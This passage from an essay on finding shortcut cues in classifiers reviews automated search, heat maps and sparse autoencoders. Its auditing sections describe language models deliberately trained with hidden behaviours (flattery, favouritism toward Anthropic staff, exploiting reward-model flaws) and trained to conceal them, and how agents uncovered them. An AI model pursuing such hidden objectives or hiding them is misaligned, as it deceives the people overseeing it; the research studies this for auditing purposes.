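A program that changes the inputs doesn't need existing errors to work from, because it can break a link between a cue and a label that holds in every available example. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system of this kind. One network writes a caption for a photograph. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. If the caption says that huskies are pulling a sled, the language model might replace them with schnauzers. The picture still shows a dog sled, so a good classifier should still label it as one.

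The researchers applied this to photographs from 15 ImageNet classes and tested four classifiers. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. It hardly changed when the generator only reconstructed the photographs, with their captions unchanged, so image generation itself didn't cause the drop. Volunteers who looked at a sample of the edited pictures thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of them.

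One result resembles the situation at the fourth hospital. According to Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023), all the test photographs of seat belts showed them inside cars, and accuracy dropped when the program moved the seat belts to a bus. No search through the original photographs could have found this, because none showed seat belts on a bus.

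Prabhu and colleagues didn't have to suspect cars or huskies, but they did choose the five kinds of change the program could make: the caption's subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture, such as a sketch instead of a photograph. The program also can't easily make changes that are hard to put into words. It might find the X-ray marker if the caption mentioned "a small metal tag beside the patient", but probably not if the caption said only "a chest X-ray".

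### Agents that test their own guesses

Newer systems choose their own experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program that uses a language model to investigate an image classifier. SAIA proposes a feature the classifier may use, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its hypothesis. To check its conclusion, it makes one set of pictures that should get high scores from the classifier and one that should get low scores. If the scores don't fit, it starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

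SAIA found undocumented cues in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, a detector set up for driving scenes, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks could be dangerous, since people also cross roads elsewhere. These findings are good evidence that an automated search can find a cue its users didn't suspect.

The researchers also built 130 test models with 18 kinds of planted cue. SAIA's conclusions predicted these models' behaviour better than those of earlier programs that had no self-checking step. SAIA did less well when the cue went against a common association, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations may limit which hypotheses it tests.

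Combinations of cues were harder to find. The team made five models that responded strongly only when two cues were present together, and SAIA identified both cues in 80% of cases. For five models that responded to either cue, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. If a hospital used SAIA on a model that relied on either the marker or the printed word "portable", it might therefore remove one cue and leave the other.

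For text, *UNMASK* has a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern. The program keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program tests whether the classifier's output shifts.

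On MNLI, the collection behind HANS, the program selected ten patterns, including shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model, on six. One pattern correlated very strongly with the label, but neither model used it. Rediscovering shared words and negation is limited evidence that the program can find unsuspected cues, because researchers had written about both for years and the language model's training data may have included that work.

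A second test used online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. People had marked which comments mentioned any of eight identities, such as a religion or race, because classifiers often treat such a mention as a sign of toxicity. The program was not given these annotations, but it found patterns for six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for individual words that predict toxicity found only insults.

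The program also flagged derogatory language, which most people would consider a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. As with the coloured digits, the test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should.

In an automated search of one dataset about which chatbot answers people prefer, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical checks. *UNMASK* acknowledges that the data might contain no such cue, or might contain one that the search's short pieces of code can't express, such as a topic or a writing style.

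### Auditing a language model from its outputs

Agents can also question a language model directly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models that the researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. There were 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. Not all of them are shortcuts, but some depend on a feature of the conversation that an auditor would have to guess. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

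The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another language model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them.

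A similar tool helped the agent expose the favouritism towards Anthropic by making the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users often said that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent made this claim itself and compared the model's feedback with what other users got. With the tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with chat alone. Nobody had to suggest the user's employer as a possible cue, because it appeared in the audited model's own text.

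Other tools led agents towards the wrong guesses. Petri, a program that tests models for worrying behaviour, starts from written descriptions of scenarios. Most of its 106 default scenarios involve chances to commit serious sabotage. In 41 of 64 runs, agents that could read Petri's results identified models that give in to users' mistakes, up from 17 with chat alone. But they identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents with Petri's results questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. Overall, agents with Petri succeeded in 30.9% of runs, less often than with chat alone.

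The agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model became more and more cheerful during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this accurately, but agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen faced the same difficulty when they designed HANS, but they could study the training data first.

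### Does a machine's guess count against the reliabilist?

Explanationists can point out that a program that proposes crosswalks and then tests them still relies on guesses. Automating the guesses doesn't support the strong version of the reliabilist's reply, that testers need no hypotheses about features. Slice discovery starts without a hypothesis, but it needs labelled errors and a measure of similarity, and someone has to interpret the result.

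However, automated guessing supports the reliabilist's main claim, that nobody has to explain how the model works. A program can suggest that huskies matter without any information about the inside of a classifier, and its users don't need a lucky hunch. Automation also makes it easy to make many guesses. If each guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming a cue, 3,000 independent guesses have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

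More guesses also produce more false alarms. If a program tests 3,000 useless guesses at the usual 5% threshold, about 150 will look significant, so it's important to check each finding again on separate data. And however many guesses a program makes, it will never find a cue that it can't express or that its language model would never propose. A hospital would probably gain more by combining programs that fail in different ways, such as one that clusters errors and one that edits films, than by running the same program again.

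A reliabilist can treat the search as another process with measurable reliability. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, 680 passed the test for the marker, and 70% of those were robust. Suppose a hospital then runs a search that catches 36% of the remaining flawed models and never flags a robust one. The share of robust models among those that pass rises to 78%, or to 92% if the search catches 80% of the flawed models. So if the hospital knows the catch rate, a search that finds nothing can provide real assurance, even if nobody knows which cues it was looking for.

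Most of the catch rates available so far come from planted cues and behaviours, which somebody had to think of first. The rates also vary a lot. Averaged across tools, the agents in AuditBench succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. A hospital that doesn't know which group its model resembles can't tell which of these rates to use.

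## Do explanations of the model escape the same dependence?

If neither the testers nor their software can generate any more cues to test, a hospital can still examine the model itself. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of what a model relies on, computed after training by a separate method. The best-known kind is a heat map, which marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. On a marked film from hospital 1, a good heat map for model B would highlight the marker, so an engineer who had never thought about markers would see it.

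If explanations regularly worked like this, explanationists would have a strong argument, because looking inside the model would remove the need to guess. But if people also need a guess to get anything useful from an explanation, the fact that testing requires one is no reason to prefer explanations.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models whose cues they had chosen. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray, but who knows nothing about the tag.

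The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. A model had to sort the hand X-rays into five stages of development. The researchers planted a cue in the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a text tag, adding stripes or blurring the background.

To check that a model had really learned to use the cue, they calculated a *spurious score*. They took images without the cue that the model had put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with it. For a cue c and a class j, the score is

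P(the model answers j after c is added, given that it didn't answer j before).

The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class. Model B would score 1 for the marker, and model A would score about 0. The score is a counterfactual test, which the researchers could run because they knew the cue.

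They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** produces heat maps. The researchers used four versions.
- **Concept activation** measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced a given answer.

They measured how similar two heat maps looked. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four versions for the hand X-rays.

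| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and a map marking only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

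The heat maps showed the tag when it was in the picture, but they didn't show the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal models, which didn't use it. An engineer could therefore reject model A because its heat map highlights a tag that has no effect on its answers.

The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four versions, the maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity below 0.4, so they did look different. This difference wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no second model to compare hers with, and the map of a hand without a tag can't show her a tag.

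This measure also assumes that she sees only images without the cue. At hospital 1, half the films have markers, so five random films would include a marked one 97% of the time. If a cue appears on only 1% of films, she would have a 61% chance of not seeing it in 50 heat maps. Heat maps should therefore be much better at exposing common cues than rare ones.

The other two methods depended more clearly on a guess. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied images of them, but it missed the blur even when given images of it. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they couldn't distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. Training-point ranking was useful only if the user started with an image that contained the cue.

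The researchers also tried a method that is supposed to find concepts without help, by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that recognise dog breeds. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

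| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation method led people to clearly reject a spurious model if they hadn't been told about the cues. Their median rating was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations made them slightly more doubtful. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training-point rankings also gave normal models a 3. Among people who had been told about the cues, only those using concept activation rejected the spurious models, and that method tests a concept that somebody has already named.

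This study is good evidence that people struggle to find an unknown cue by looking at individual explanations, but it dates from 2022, covers only image models and tests methods from 2018 or earlier. Researchers have since developed sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can often name, and programs that use a language model to name those parts. They have also built activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. The study also left out an older method, which compares heat maps across a whole dataset and had already found a cue that people had missed.

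### A tag that nobody had noticed

That method comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They first compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier. Both had learned to recognise objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately.

To make heat maps, the researchers divided each model's output score among the pixels. In the neural network's maps, the horse and rider received the largest shares. In the older model's maps, the largest shares went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had missed these tags for many years.

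Lapuschkin and colleagues then ran counterfactual tests. Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly weakened the older model's answer but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag was easy to see once a heat map highlighted it, because it was small, distinct and far from the horse. Tags were also common enough that ten random horse pictures would include at least one 89% of the time. A partial-input test with the horses covered would probably have shown that something was wrong, but it wouldn't have shown that the tag was responsible.

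Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar maps. It found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

The program then showed that the neural network was using the padding around pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. They had already looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object and missed this. Changing how they filled in the edges strongly affected the network's answers.

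The tag and the padding are better evidence for explanations than any planted cue, because nobody added them as a test. But they don't show how many other cues the method missed. Grouping heat maps also can't reveal a cue that the maps don't show, such as the blur in the hand X-rays.

### COVID-19 classifiers that failed at new hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using the same approach as several recent papers. The positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital. When the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The drop remained when the researchers tried simpler models and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if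 a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

They then made heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The maps also highlighted the edges of the film and the outline of the heart. Next, they trained a second kind of network to make negative films look positive and vice versa. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as one would hope, but it also changed the side markers and the borders.

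They altered films by hand to check these suggestions. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative film changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the film made the networks more likely to predict COVID-19.

The outside test had already shown that something was wrong, and side markers were an obvious possible cause two years after Zech and colleagues found the metal token. The patient's position better supports the case for explanations. It was related to the diagnosis in both the original and the Spanish films, so a model could use it and still do well in Spain. The outside test therefore couldn't expose this cue, but the heat maps drew attention to it.

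DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing at outside hospitals may not be enough, and that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. Their experiments support the first conclusion well, but the second goes further than the evidence. A radiographer who knows how hospitals position very ill patients could also have suggested this cue. The researchers confirmed it by moving the shoulders, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

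### Sparse autoencoders

Heat maps highlight a region, such as the optic disc, but don't show which feature of it matters. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with this. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. A person or a language model then names each component after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers often call these components features, but a network can represent something, such as a marker, without its answers depending on it.

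*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover things they don't already know about. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this on X-rays of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), where Zech and colleagues had warned about chest tubes. Their training set contained 576 X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a chest tube, and 576 that showed neither, so a classifier could label them all correctly just by detecting the tubes.

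The autoencoder had 12,288 components, with 64 active at a time. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of films and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how spurious each one was, without giving it any labels for tubes. It rated 38 of them at least 8 out of 10, including components for chest tubes, the wires of heart monitors, printed text and the borders of the film.

The researchers then used these components to train classifiers to rely less on the cues. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of pneumothorax and tube, present or absent. An ordinary classifier was right 33.3% of the time in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on a balanced set of films. Several of the classifiers trained with the automatically chosen components reached at least 56.0% in their worst group.

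This shows that a program can pick out tubes from a network's internal activity without any films labelled as having tubes. It is weaker evidence that the program can find a cue nobody suspects. Its instructions were to look for medical equipment or anything else unrelated to the disease, which is a large hint. The researchers also built their method using 600 films balanced for tubes, and they chose its settings by checking accuracy on a similar set. A developer who had never thought of tubes couldn't have prepared either set.

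Another recent method describes what an audio classifier relies on. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested it with five planted cues, four of which the models learned to use. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in models that had none. These are good results, but four shortcuts are too few to give a reliable success rate.

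### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model would recommend films when nobody had asked, because it had learned that reward models score such recommendations highly.

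Some of the methods Marks and colleagues tried needed only the model's outputs. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the flaws, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who took 100 independent samples would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one such clue, but would still have to recognise it.

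In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with an openly available Llama model. After they trained the model not to reveal its objective, both methods failed almost completely. They then examined the 20 components of a sparse autoencoder that were most active just before the model's answers. One was active when the model gave unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or did other things that the flawed reward models were supposed to favour.

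The researchers already knew about the hidden objective, which helped them see why this component mattered. In the original Llama model, the component responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who looked it up might have ignored it. The researchers didn't ask teams to audit the new model, and say they are unsure whether finding the component would have helped.

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, allows a more direct comparison because the same auditing agent used both kinds of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best tools overall needed only the models' outputs, and that tools for looking inside the models helped mainly with the easier ones. But for some behaviours, looking inside made a large difference. On one set of models trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent never identified the behaviour through ordinary chat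 but did so in 88% of runs with an activation oracle.

A sparse autoencoder also helped with this behaviour. The agent saw a list of the components most active on 50 ordinary prompts, and several of these components concerned AI policy. It guessed that the model had unusual views on regulation and confirmed this by asking the model about them. But such lists are long, and agents often struggled to decide which components were relevant when they didn't know what to look for.

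### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

In the cases where looking inside the model exposed a real cue, researchers used an explanation to form a hypothesis and then tested it. Explanations can therefore serve as a source of hypotheses, alongside expert knowledge and automated search.

The tests matter because explanations raise false alarms. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, 680 passed the test for the marker, of which 475 were robust and 205 used a spurious cue. Suppose an explanation method names a suspicious cue for 40% of the flawed models and 20% of the robust ones. A hospital that rejected every flagged model would then reject more robust models (95) than flawed ones (82).

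The hospital could instead run a counterfactual test for each cue the explanation method flagged. If these tests are as accurate as the marker test, about 90 of the 95 robust models will pass, and 78 of the 82 flawed models will fail. Robust models then make up 79% of those that remain, up from 70%. The false alarms do little harm, but 123 flawed models remain because the method never flagged them.

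This use of explanations fits the weak version of the reliabilist's reply, in which experts guide the testing. Testers can check an idea in the same way whether it came from a radiographer or a heat map. The strong version, in which testers need no hypotheses about features, is harder to defend, because testers in the COVID-19 study needed a hypothesis to expose the models' reliance on the patient's position.

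Explanationists could reply that people did need an explanation if nothing else would have led them to the tag on the horse pictures. That may be true in this case, but it would show only that explanations are necessary for finding some cues. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can justifiably rely on a model without an explanation.

### A cue that no score can reveal

There is also a mathematical argument for looking inside. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, describe two models that behave identically on all the available data. Suppose v is 1 if a film has a green sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and no film in the test data has one. One model gives each film x a score s(x). The other gives it

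s(x) + W × v,

where W is a large number. Since v is always 0 in the test data, both models give every film the same score. No measure of their accuracy or confidence on those data can separate them. If hospitals later start using green stickers, the second model will fail. Someone who could read its internal weights would see W.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove this and conclude that detecting such a flaw before a model is in use requires access to the model's inner workings. But their theorem covers only the model's answers on data like the test data. A tester who can't see the weights can still put a green sticker on a film and run the model again. The tester has to think of trying stickers, though, which reading the weights seems to make unnecessary.

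When a model's inputs are a short list of named quantities, such as age and blood pressure, inspecting its weights doesn't require a guess about which features it uses. A reader can notice a weight on an irrelevant quantity, though a tester could also find it by changing each quantity in turn. With X-rays, the inputs are pixels, so no weight is labelled as representing a feature such as a green sticker.

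The proposed check also compares a model's sensitivity to each input with a reference, and flags the model if the two differ greatly. Somebody has to choose that reference. If it came from a model that uses the metal marker, other models that use the marker in the same way would pass the check.

### Explanations that need hypotheses of their own

An explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they ran.

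In a similar test, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. They found that patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether the reviews were positive. They also list earlier studies in which heat maps and sparse autoencoders gave plausible results for random networks.

An obvious precaution is to apply the same method to a random network and see whether the results look just as good. Méloux and colleagues recommend this but consider it a very weak test, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. To show that a model uses the lungs, a researcher would then have to say what else it might be using, as when choosing between hospitals 2 and 3.

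Researchers also sometimes disable a part of a network that seems important and find that the answers don't change, because another part does the same job. A tester faces the same difficulty with a model that responds to either a marker or the word "portable", because erasing only one has no effect.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two checks on explanation methods. Each method should first give consistent results in relevantly similar cases, and different methods should then agree with each other. They require both because several methods can agree and all be wrong. But someone has to decide which cases are relevantly similar. A person who expects a heat map to stay the same when a film becomes slightly darker, but to change when the marker disappears, already has a view about which differences matter.

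If explanations also need hypotheses, explanationists can't argue for their view by pointing out that testing depends on guesses. This doesn't help the strong version of the reliabilist's reply, since problems with explanations don't make undirected tests better. The weak version is unaffected because it already includes the concession that people need background knowledge to choose a test.

### When the explanation is accurate

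Suppose someone solves these problems, and a hospital has both a reliable model and a completely accurate explanation of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even this doesn't show that the model works as the phenomenon does. People check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves how the disease itself works.

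The first of the argument's three cases is the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on side markers and failed at new hospitals. The heat maps accurately showed that the networks used both the markers and the lungs, but not that only the lungs were legitimate evidence. To know that, people had to know where the films came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, a cue, perhaps the patient's position, agrees with the diagnosis at every hospital where anyone can test. A model that uses position and a model that uses the lungs then give the same answers on every available film, so no score can distinguish them.

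A patient who has the disease but is positioned like a healthy patient would be enough to distinguish the two models. No such patient turns up by chance, so a tester has to alter a film or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. The tester must know something about X-rays to do either. An accurate explanation would distinguish the models when no score could, so it is more useful here than Oh and Jin's argument might imply. But a person would still have to recognise that position isn't a sign of disease.

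In the third case, a model is right about every possible input. Two such models could still reach their answers in different ways, only one of which resembles how the disease works. A scientist who studied an accurate explanation of the model that resembles the disease would believe something true about the disease, but only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks. Developers can avoid this by building medical knowledge into the model, but then the knowledge comes from them, not from the explanation.

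The third case matters to scientists who hope to learn about a disease from a model, but not much to a hospital worried about shortcuts, because neither model ever makes a mistake. Oh and Jin accept that people can be justified in believing a reliable model's predictions without knowing why they are right, so their argument is compatible with reliabilism about predictions. It is more of a problem for an explanationist who thinks that an accurate account of the model is enough to show why its outputs are right, since showing this also requires knowledge of the disease.

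The second case is a problem for the strong version of the reliabilist's reply, because a tester could collect scores from every available hospital and still miss the cue. The cue does no harm while it keeps working, but it could fail if a hospital later changes how it positions patients. On the weak version, a radiographer who knows this could happen can ask for an altered film before the hospital uses the model.
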